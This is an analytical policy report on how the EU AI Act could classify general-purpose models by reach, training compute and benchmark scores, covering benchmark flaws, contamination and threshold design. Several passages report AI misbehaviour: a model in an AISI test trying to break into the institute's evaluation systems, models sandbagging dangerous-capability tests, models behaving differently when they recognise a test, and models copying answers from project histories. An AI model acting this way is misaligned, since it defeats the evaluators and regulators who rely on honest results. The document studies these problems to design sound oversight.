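The risk from a model can also grow with its reach, even if the model itself doesn't change. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the same JRC collection, focuses mainly on bias. A chatbot influences what information its users see and how that information is presented. A slight political slant, a gender stereotype in a story or a misleading answer about climate change may hardly affect one person, but the effects add up across many users.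 If a slanted model changed the views of one user in 1,000, it would influence 50 people if it had 50,000 users and 20,000 people if it had 20 million.

An unexceptional model can cause harm through its reach as easily as a leading one. Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so these harms are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities. They also say that the harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now", mostly through ordinary use, while experts disagree about how likely catastrophic harms are.

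They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article that a model wrote doesn't count, because otherwise every internet user would be within reach of every major model. Each month, companies that give many people access to models would report, for each model:

- registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests through an app or website;
- internet addresses that did the same without registering;
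- users who did so through an API, the connection that lets other software call the model.

The API figure alone can be far too low, because one API customer may run an app with two million users. The app's operator would therefore report its own users, and the regulator would add up the figures from all companies. If three companies hosted the same open model for 1.5 million, 1 million and 800,000 people, the model's reach would be about 3.3 million, minus any overlap.

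Röttger and colleagues reject easier sources of data on use, such as download counts and news coverage, which measure popularity instead, and surveys, whose respondents often don't know which model they are using. They expect that companies would have to report once they serve thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. These figures are guesses because there is little public information about use in the EU, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing the thresholds.

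Counting each model separately has a drawback. When a developer moves its users from one version to the next, the old version's reach falls sharply and the new one's rises sharply, even if both have the same bias. A developer could also spread its users over several similar versions to keep each below the threshold.

The main objection, which Röttger and colleagues raise themselves, is that a reach criterion would extend the strictest duties well beyond frontier models. More companies would have to comply, the regulator would need expertise in social effects as well as security, and attention could shift away from the most dangerous models. Some governments may see bias as a political question rather than a safety problem.

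The duties are a further difficulty because, in the draft code of practice that Röttger and colleagues examined, the four risks that providers must always assess all come from frontier capabilities. Protecting a model's weights against theft does not reduce its political slant, particularly if the weights are already public. Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the other duties are general enough to cover bias, and that a provider could include bias tests in its risk report. That is possible, but the code treats such risks as secondary, so classifying a popular model could require much security work and do little to change the behaviour that caused concern.

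Low reach doesn't make a model safe either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm without being released to the public. During one AISI test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the model's number of customers would not have indicated that risk.

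### The missing outcome

Testing whether a score predicts systemic risk would require enough recorded cases of large harm to compare the scores of models that caused it with the scores of models that didn't. Such harms are rare, and if none are on record, every model has the same outcome and a correlation can't be calculated. The absence of harm is also only weak evidence of safety. If 100 comparable models were each in use for a year without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per model per year, at 95% confidence. Researchers therefore have to use proxies for large harms.

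Uplift studies compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. In one AISI study, non-experts who used leading models to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that ratio would put the success rate with a model at about 34%. Such a study can show that a model helps with one step of a dangerous process, which a multiple-choice test can't, but not whether someone with harmful intentions would obtain the materials, complete the other steps and escape notice.

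Uplift studies also check whether benchmarks miss something. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier biology benchmarks tested models with a single query, which probably underestimates how much they help over a long conversation. An attacker can also combine several models. To validate a capability index, though, researchers would need comparable uplift results for many models with different scores, and each result requires a new group of participants.

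Experts can assess events that have never happened, and can weigh skills, safeguards, access and motives together. Their judgement is most useful for working out which steps an attack requires and where a model would help. But nobody can check estimates of unprecedented disasters against a track record. The experts have usually seen the benchmark results too, so if they consider high-scoring models dangerous, their view is not fully independent evidence that the scores predict risk.

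Incidents are the only proxy for risk based on real outcomes, but they reflect much more than capability. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, documented malicious use of language models before 2025 was mostly assistive, such as writing better phishing messages. This may reflect what the models could do, what criminals wanted or what investigators noticed.

The release of Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to attribute a real-world change to a model's ability. Epoch AI counted serious software vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations and found that the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These were mostly defensive discoveries rather than harms. Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview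 found only one minor vulnerability.

Small incidents are common enough to compare with capability scores, if researchers also account for how many people use each model and how closely it is monitored. Researchers do not know whether the models that cause many small incidents are also the most likely to cause a large one.

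## What makes benchmark scores unreliable?

Researchers have too few recorded cases of large harm to test whether a capability score predicts risk, but they can test whether it measures capability. Before attaching legal duties to a score, a regulator would want evidence on four points.

For construct validity, Kearns explains that several tests of mathematics should largely agree with one another, and more closely than they do with tests of other skills. Predictive validity requires the score to predict results on new tasks, including for models not used to build the formula. Reliability means that repeated runs give nearly the same score. The regulator also needs to know the miss rate, which is the share of models with high-impact capabilities that score below the threshold.

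The miss rate is the hardest to establish because it requires a group of models that independent evidence already places in the class. If a regulator had 20 such models and the test identified all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Models from the same few developers also tend to share methods and data, so 20 models provide less evidence than 20 independent cases. Hobbhahn and colleagues report no miss rate for their combined score.

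### What reviewers found

Most benchmarks come with little of this evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality being measured | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
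| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of qualities whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from whatever datasets were easy to obtain. This can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that exam is weak evidence of how well the model handles large numbers.

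These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks and sorts the problems into nine groups. All seven authors work at the JRC, though the views in the paper are their own. Because the review selected studies that criticise benchmarks, it is a better guide to which problems can occur than to how common they are.

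Eriksson and colleagues give the example of a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive images also showed a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, and the system had learned to detect the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a study of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks. No more than ten had repeated their tests or reported statistical significance, and only four supplied the scripts needed to reproduce the results.

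### Tests that no longer separate the leaders

MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, is a typical case of saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be random noise.

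Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' saturation rule, MMLU would stay in use until the three best models all scored at least 99%, within one percentage point of the maximum. Even if the regulator lowered the maximum to 93.5% to allow for the faulty questions, all three would have to reach 92.5%.

The rule is even stricter for the small benchmarks in the proposed basket. The table shows how many mistakes each of the three best models could make in a single run before the rule stopped applying.

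| Benchmark | Tasks | Mistakes allowed per model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 1 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 50 | 0 |

Two errors in GPQA-diamond's answer key would be enough to keep it in the basket of benchmarks permanently, unless the models happened to give the same wrong answers.

A better rule would compare the gaps between the leading models with the error in their scores. In the JRC example, the 3.1-point gap between the first and third models on HumanEval is about 1.3 times its standard error, so a single run can't reliably show which model is better. By this standard, HumanEval could no longer reliably distinguish the leading models by early 2025. MATH was probably close to that point, judging by DeepSeek's own result for R1.

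A saturated test can still screen out weak models, as MMLU-Pro could long after it had stopped distinguishing the leading models from one another. But comparing a model with the most advanced ones requires tests that still distinguish among them.

METR's time horizon estimates become erratic when the tasks are too easy, rather than clustering near a maximum. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, having one programmer attempt a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

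### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, also in the proposed basket, consists of 500 faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix. The project's own tests, which the model can't see, determine whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping the ones that seemed sound.

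In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task's tests work only if the solution contains a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions.
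- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three.

The audit found about 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, which it described as relatively low. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

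Even a 10% error rate in a benchmark matters a great deal for the best models, because faulty tests cause a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose one task in ten is impossible because its tests are wrong. A model that can solve half of the other tasks scores 45%, and faulty tests cause 18% of its failures. If a model can solve 95% of the other tasks, its score is 85.5% and that share rises to 69%.

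The saturation rule would not have removed SWE-bench Verified either. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, still far below 99%. If the regulator had known about the 82 flawed tasks and lowered the maximum to 83.6%, the best score would still have been 2.7 points below it.

Automated tests can also pass work that people would reject. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have refused to merge many of them. The sample covered 95 of the 500 tasks. For a regulator, this is a problem of construct validity, because passing the tests does not guarantee that the software work is acceptable.

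Flawed tasks do not necessarily change how models rank. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined a similar benchmark with 98 graded stages of work. In 25 of them, tests relied on a name or file path the agent could not have known. Parts of the software with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed scores within projects but left the overall ranking largely unchanged. A threshold based on a reference model is therefore less vulnerable to this fault than a fixed score, although a model very close to the reference could still be placed on the wrong side of the threshold.

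Benchmark makers can also avoid these flaws. Ding found them in at least a third of the tasks whose descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, but in almost none of the tasks that the makers had screened or written to match the tests.

### Questions the model has already seen

SWE-bench Verified is also contaminated, because its tasks and their solutions are public. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's ID.

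GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. The model may have worked out some of the missing details. In at least one task, though, its written reasoning included details from the release notes of the software it was supposed to fix.

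Older examples show the same pattern. Eriksson and colleagues report that in a 2023 test, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces that were published before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and another programming benchmark, which found a performance gap of between 32% and 62.5% between the questions most and least similar to training data. Some of that gap may be due to difficulty, since programming problems that are common in training data are often also easier.

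OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but that advice lasted five months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The best score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to Ganhotra. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored more than about 70%. Models must therefore have solved some broken tasks by guessing hidden requirements, or by remembering or finding the answers.

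Even if a model hasn't seen the answers in training, it may find them during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. In its own tests on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes every change made after the fault was reported and blocks network access, but these precautions can't remove what a model learned in training.

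Developers rarely disclose enough for outsiders to judge how much overlap between training and test data affects scores. A 2024 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues found that only nine of 30 models came with any report on this overlap. More recent releases sometimes include a warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

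Contamination usually makes a model look stronger than it is. If the reference model was trained on the benchmark questions, the threshold becomes too high and the test misses other models that it should identify. In the JRC formula, inflating the reference model's GPQA-diamond result by five points would raise the threshold by about 0.16, three times the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

### How much the set-up matters

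A model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing power that testers provide. In the JRC example, an output limit caused DeepSeek-R1's low rank, which was an extreme case. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved the tools and software environment it used for SWE-bench Verified and raised the limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested important models, their scores rose significantly even though the models had not changed. A regulator that tested a new model after such an upgrade and compared its score with the reference model's old score would mistake better testing for greater capability.

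The choice of tools in a benchmark can favour some developers' models. Epoch AI gives models one file-editing tool in Anthropic's style and another in OpenAI's, because other developers often adopt these formats. A model trained to use a different format might score lower even if it can program just as well.

Developers also don't all use the same tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out those 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the real effect to be far smaller.

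Developers often publish scores without describing the tools, prompts and sampling behind them. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes a week in September when published results suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at agentic coding than GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubts that the comparison was fair, given how few of these details developers publish.

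A regulator can require every developer to use one standard test set-up, which makes scores easier to compare but may suit some models badly. It can instead let each developer use the set-up that works best for its model, which comes closer to measuring what the model can do. The standard set-up in the JRC proposal is suitable for ranking models, but the best available set-up is more informative about whether a model could be dangerous in skilled hands.

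### When a low score is worth having

The faults described so far are accidental or come from companies pursuing high scores, which attract customers and investors. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Under the EU AI Act, however, a low score may help a developer avoid the strictest duties.

A 2024 experiment, also cited by Eriksson and colleagues, showed that a developer could make a model underperform on selected tests. Researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and both did so while performing normally on harmless tests. The researchers also trained models to hide particular skills or to reach a chosen score. The experiment is not evidence that any company has done this to avoid regulation.

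A few deliberate mistakes would be enough to change the class of a model near the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish weakening the model itself from testing it badly, and suggest several countermeasures.

**Fixed procedures** leave a provider little freedom to influence scores on question-and-answer tests, as long as they also set the output limit. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that providers could more easily make a model underperform on agent tests, where results depend on tools and software that are harder to standardise. A fixed procedure also can't reveal whether a provider has trained the model to do worse.

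**Hidden test sets** let the regulator compare a model's results on public questions with its results on similar secret ones. A model that had memorised the public questions would do worse on the secret ones, and a model trained to fail the public questions would do better. The comparison can detect only fairly large differences. For a model with GPT-4o's score and two sets of 198 questions each, the gap would have to be about ten percentage points to exceed two standard errors. If the provider had weakened the model's scientific ability in general, both scores would fall and the comparison would not reveal it.

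**Reputational damage** deters underperformance because customers may see a low score as a sign of a poor product. This deterrent works well when the regulator and customers look at the same score. But companies have stopped reporting MMLU, and OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in 2026. A low score does a provider little harm once customers no longer care about the benchmark, so the deterrent is weakest for older tests. A provider can also advertise other results. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a score on a private programming benchmark without describing its contents. The regulator could at least require providers to submit every score they have published or shown to customers, and to explain any large discrepancy.

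Whistleblowers and statistical analysis are meant to enforce a ban on deliberately training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. An insider may know about a deliberate scheme, but has nothing to report if the questions entered the training data by accident. Statistical checks can find unusual patterns, such as a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones, but they can't easily distinguish a moderately weakened model from one that is simply weaker.

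**The regulator's own result** would take precedence over the provider's if it were substantially better and obtained with the methods the provider claimed to have used. This is the strongest of the measures, because a provider that tests badly on purpose can expect the regulator to discover it. Its main weakness is that the regulator is limited to the provider's stated methods. If those are poor, the regulator's result will be too, so a rule should let the regulator use better ones. The regulator would also need access to the model, enough skilled staff to test it, and a definition of "substantially". Always taking the higher of two noisy results would make scores slightly too high, by about 1.1 points on average if each result has an independent standard error of two points.

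### Public or secret questions?

Providers need a benchmark's questions to assess their own models. Publishing the questions lets a provider see how its model scores before it contacts the Commission, and lets others check the result. But published questions soon end up in training data, and a provider that knows exactly which questions count can prepare its model for them.

Secret questions stay valid longer, and in its February audit OpenAI recommended investing in privately written tests. But to test a closed model, the regulator usually has to send the questions to the provider's computers, where the provider could record them. The regulator would therefore need a contractual ban on keeping the questions, a secure copy of the model, or new questions for each round.

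Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside engineers could identify the flaws in SWE-bench because anyone can read its tasks. If a secret benchmark had the same flaws, a provider would see only its score and could not argue that the test was wrong. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail that includes how reviewers checked the tasks, what they removed, what requirements the tests leave unstated, what the makers did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. An independent auditor could check a secret test in the same way without publishing the questions.

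Providers could assess their own models with public questions, and the regulator could check some of the results with secret questions of the same type and difficulty. The regulator could publish the secret questions as it replaced them, which would let outsiders look for errors.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers and outside evaluators reported in 2025 and 2026 that advanced models can often recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models also gave worse answers when circumstances suggested that doing well would have unwelcome consequences for them. According to Mowshowitz's review, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

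A model that recognises a test will underperform only if something also causes it to do badly, such as an instruction from the developer or a tendency that training produced by accident. Any model trained on enough exams can recognise a multiple-choice chemistry question as a test, but developers train their models to answer such questions correctly. Underperformance therefore seems less likely on ordinary benchmarks than on tests of dangerous skills, where a model may have learned to refuse or hold back, and a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of ability.

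A high score is strong evidence of capability once testers have ruled out contamination and cheating, because a model can't regularly solve new, hard problems without the skill to do so. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, the tests may be faulty, the set-up may not suit the model, or the developer or the model may have deliberately kept the score low.

A low score is less reassuring when the test has a high miss rate, meaning that many capable models score below the threshold. Suppose 30 out of 100 models have high-impact capabilities and the other 70 all score below the threshold. If the test misses 2% of the capable models, fewer than one in 100 of the low-scoring models is capable. If it misses 20%, the proportion is about one in 13. Evaluators need to measure the miss rate to know which figure applies, and models that underperform on purpose would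 make it harder to measure.

Further checks can make a low score more convincing. The regulator can look for inconsistent results, such as a model that fails a biology test but does well on laboratory problems that require the same knowledge. It can also ask for brief extra training on similar questions. If the score jumps after a few examples, the model probably had the skill already, whereas slow improvement suggests it is learning something new. The extra training requires access to the model's weights or to a service for training it further, which the developer of a closed model would have to provide.

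## How should compute and capability measures be combined in a rule?

Training compute and benchmarks have different strengths and weaknesses. Lawmakers can combine the two measures in at least five ways, most of which the EU AI Act already permits.

| Design | How it works | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | A model enters the strictest class if it exceeds the compute threshold or shows high capability | Permitted: compute creates a presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold |
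| Both are required | A model enters only if it exceeds the compute threshold and shows high capability | Not permitted as the text stands, because compute alone creates the presumption |
| Compute first, then tests | Only models above the compute threshold take the tests | Permitted for choosing safeguards, but not for deciding who enters the class |
| Tests as rebuttal | A model above the compute threshold leaves the class if its provider shows that it is weak | Permitted, but only "exceptionally" |
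| Tests to recalibrate | The regulator uses test results to decide where the compute threshold should be | Permitted, through a delegated act |

The third design has two versions. In Heim and Koessler's, tests determine which safeguards a model needs, so a model that scores low still receives some scrutiny. In the other, a low score exempts the model entirely, so the rule has the same effect as requiring both measures. Neither version catches a capable model below the compute threshold.

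### An invented example with 100 models

Suppose 10 of 100 hypothetical models have high-impact capabilities. A compute threshold catches 8 of these 10 but also wrongly includes 12 of the other 90. A set of benchmarks catches 7 and wrongly includes 5. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so the benchmarks are no more likely to miss a high-impact model that the compute threshold misses than one it catches.

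Compute misses 20% of the high-impact models and benchmarks miss 30%, so both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. A rule that either measure can trigger therefore catches 94% of the 10 high-impact models. A rule that requires both catches 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. False alarms are calculated the same way. The fractions are averages over many such groups of models.

| Rule | High-impact models caught | False alarms | Share of the class that belongs there |
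|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Benchmarks alone | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| Either is enough | 9.4 | 16.3 | 37% |
| Both are required | 5.6 | 0.7 | 89% |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a high-impact model than to burden the developer of a weaker one. If a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm, requiring a model to meet both the compute and benchmark thresholds does the least harm. If a miss is more than about 4.7 times as bad, requiring only one of the two, whichever it is, does the least harm. Between those values, using benchmarks alone is best. Compute alone is never best in this example because the calculation leaves out its main advantages, that it is cheap to measure and available early.

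The EU AI Act seems to treat missing a high-impact model as a more serious error than wrongly classifying a model as high-impact. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) infer this in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, from the Act's procedures, which make it easier to add a model to the high-impact class than to remove one. They also note that concern about Europe's competitiveness may be making policymakers more worried about wrongly including models.

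### When both measures miss the same models

If the three high-impact models that the benchmarks miss include the two that compute misses, a rule that accepts either measure catches only 8 models, the same as compute alone, and adds about four false alarms. A rule that requires both catches 7, the same as benchmarks alone. If the two measures miss entirely different models, accepting either catches all 10 and requiring both catches only 5.

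Compute and capability measures are likely to miss different models in many cases. Distillation, for example, can keep a model below the compute threshold without making it worse at exams.

Other models could escape both measures. A new kind of model may get its abilities from methods that add little to the compute total, and it may also run into faults in older test software, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it reached the output limit. A small model trained mainly for biology could have modest compute and modest general scores. A developer trying to avoid the rules could understate its compute and lower its scores. These are some of the models a regulator would most want to find, and it is probably too optimistic to assume that the two measures miss them independently.

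Adding another general benchmark would help little, since it would tend to miss the same models as the others. Different kinds of evidence, such as tests of specific dangerous skills or reports of incidents, would help more. Checking a few random models that neither measure flagged would reveal little. In the example, the roughly 75 unflagged models include an average of 0.6 high-impact models if the errors are independent and 2 if the misses overlap completely. In either case, a random sample of ten would usually contain none.

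### Using tests to rebut or recalibrate

A rebuttal procedure can turn a compute rule into one that requires both high compute and a high benchmark score. If every provider above the compute threshold submitted its benchmark results and the Commission exempted every model with a low score, the rule would drop 11.3 of the 12 false alarms, but also 2.4 of the 8 high-impact models. Providers would have no reason to submit results that counted against them, so the tests could only reduce the number of models the rule covers.

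The word "exceptionally" in Article 52 and the burden of proof on the provider limit this effect. The regulator could limit it further by setting a stricter standard for leaving the class than for entering it. A model slightly below the reference model would stay in the class, and one far below it on several tests could leave. This would also reduce the incentive for deliberate underperformance, because a provider would have to make its model miss far more than a few questions.

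Recalibration uses test results to adjust the compute threshold, without making any model's classification depend on its own score. The regulator tests a sample of models with known compute on both sides of the threshold. For each possible threshold, it counts the models below it that match the most capable models and the models above it that don't, then chooses the threshold whose errors are most acceptable. Developers can still predict their legal position before training. Such a count for models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would make it easier to judge the advice to raise the threshold to 10^26.

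However, no compute threshold can include a stronger model and exclude a weaker one that used more compute. In the JRC example, Llama 3.1 405B used almost five times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B but scored lower, so any threshold that includes Qwen also includes Llama. Benchmark errors can also mislead the regulator. If a strong model above the current threshold gets a wrongly low score, the regulator counts it as weak, and raising the threshold looks safer than it is.

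### Why the test comes later

Bommasani and colleagues call the moment when a quantity becomes measurable its "determination time". A developer can estimate compute before training, but evaluation results require a finished model, and effects on society appear only after release. A rule can't govern how a developer handles training data or protects a model's weights from theft during training if the developer learns only after training that the rule applies.

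| Stage | What is known | What the regulator can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute and forecasts of test scores | Whether to presume high-impact capabilities |
| After pretraining | Actual compute so far and pretraining loss | Whether the model needs early attention |
| Before release | Results of capability tests | Whether to accept a rebuttal or designate a model that compute missed |
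| After release | Number of users, incidents and new ways to use the model | Whether to designate the model or reassess it |

A combined rule can therefore use compute to trigger the duties that have to start during training, and later use tests to confirm the classification or extend it to other models. However, this leaves an efficient model below the compute threshold without extra duties until someone tests it. If its weights are already public by then, classifying the model can't undo their release.

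The Commission accepts forecast scores in a rebuttal, but providers benefit from low scores, so their forecasts should be checked once the model exists. The Commission could make any exemption from the class conditional on that check.

### Where to set the capability threshold

Someone still has to decide how capable a model must be to count as high-impact. A regulator can set this threshold by naming a reference model, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. The threshold then stays at a fixed level of ability until the regulator replaces that model. Each replacement raises the threshold, so the regulator must decide which older models it is willing to stop treating as high-impact.

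A rule could also set its threshold by how far a model lags behind the best ones. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. They quote a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a frontier model outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. Brundage and colleagues say the main difference is that their definition also covers systems, which can combine a model with tools and other software.

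Under both definitions, which models are covered depends on the pace of progress in ways that have little to do with danger. If no developer improved on the best model for a year, the Forum's class could shrink to that one model, even if those just behind it were dangerous. When progress is fast, many models can outperform the best model from a year earlier. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and intend their definition mainly for research and policy discussion.

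A model can also drop out of the class under a relative threshold even though its abilities haven't changed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the leading model scores 154 on a capability index, the leaders gain 15 points a year, and the threshold is the best score from a year earlier, 139. A model that scores 150 is in the class. After about nine months, the threshold passes 150 and the model drops out.

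There is a case for removing an older model from the strictest class once better ones are available. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the older model then adds less to what attackers can do. Defenders have also had time to prepare, and the regulator has limited staff. But attackers may still prefer an older model if it costs less or refuses fewer requests. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of models outside the strictest class have no duty to report serious incidents, even if people die. Removing a model from the class could therefore leave the regulator with less information about it while people continue to use it.

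There is also no procedure for reassessing models that enter the class through the compute threshold. If a capability threshold had the same gap, an old model scoring 150 would stay in the class while a new model with the same score would not enter it.

An absolute threshold tied to a particular harm avoids these results. For example, a model could qualify once it can complete a realistic attack on a defended computer network, or once it raises non-experts' success at a dangerous laboratory task by a set amount. Its classification would then depend on its own capabilities, regardless of how other models perform. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that AI companies' safety frameworks, some of which set explicit capability levels for particular risks, could help people agree on such thresholds.

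One drawback of an absolute threshold is that more and more models exceed it as training becomes cheaper. It also fits poorly with the definition in Article 3, which compares models with one another. And researchers have little evidence on what level of test performance corresponds to a serious increase in real harm.

Brundage and colleagues mention a mixed solution for narrow models with dangerous skills, in which a model would qualify by exceeding either a general threshold or one for a specific risk. But each added threshold creates more false alarms. Five independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of the weaker models would together flag about 23% of them, so each test would need a high threshold.

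### Six-monthly updates and legal certainty

Erben and colleagues want the Commission to review the compute threshold twice a year, and Vanschoren proposes reviewing benchmarks about as often. At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, leading models gain 7.5 points between such reviews, more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. With yearly reviews, the threshold would be up to 15 points out of date.

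But the Parliament and the Council can take up to six months to consider a delegated act. One update could still be under scrutiny when the next was due, even before counting the Commission's drafting time. A company might also plan a training run under one threshold and release the model under another. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the issue as an early test of whether the Act can adapt while remaining predictable.

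Writing the method into the law, instead of its latest result, would reduce this conflict. A delegated act could define the reference model as, for example, the highest-scoring model that had been widely available for a year. The reference would then change on fixed dates without a new act. Each model could be judged by the reference in force when its provider notified the Commission, so a later update would not affect a decision already made. This approach would work less well when the tests needed replacing, because choosing new ones requires judgement. An automatic rule could also adopt a reference model whose score was wrong, so someone would need the power to stop an update.

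### Who runs the tests, and what they cost

Letting providers run the tests is the cheapest option for the public but also the easiest to abuse. Bommasani and colleagues cite AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them. However, capability scores are in one respect easier to verify than compute figures, because outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test, while checking a compute figure may require access to data-centre records.

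The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents and run its own evaluations. But Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. They estimate that only a few hundred people across all non-profit and government organisations work full-time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI.

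The direct cost of a basic classification test is modest. Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' cost limits, their set of six benchmarks would require at most about $6,000 and 18 working days per model.

| Models tested in the invented example | Maximum running cost | Maximum staff time |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 above the compute threshold | $120,000 | 360 working days |
| All 100 | $600,000 | 1,800 working days |

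The $6,000 is less than 0.1% of a developer's $7 million chip rental bill. The regulator's staff time is the larger problem, because 1,800 working days would occupy about eight people for a year. Using compute as a first filter saves four-fifths of this work but leaves models below the threshold untested. A cheap screening test for those models would be a reasonable compromise, since most providers already run suitable benchmarks.

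These ceilings cover only running existing tests. Writing new questions, keeping them secret and measuring human performance on long tasks cost extra. Tests of dangerous capabilities also need specialists and deeper access to the model.

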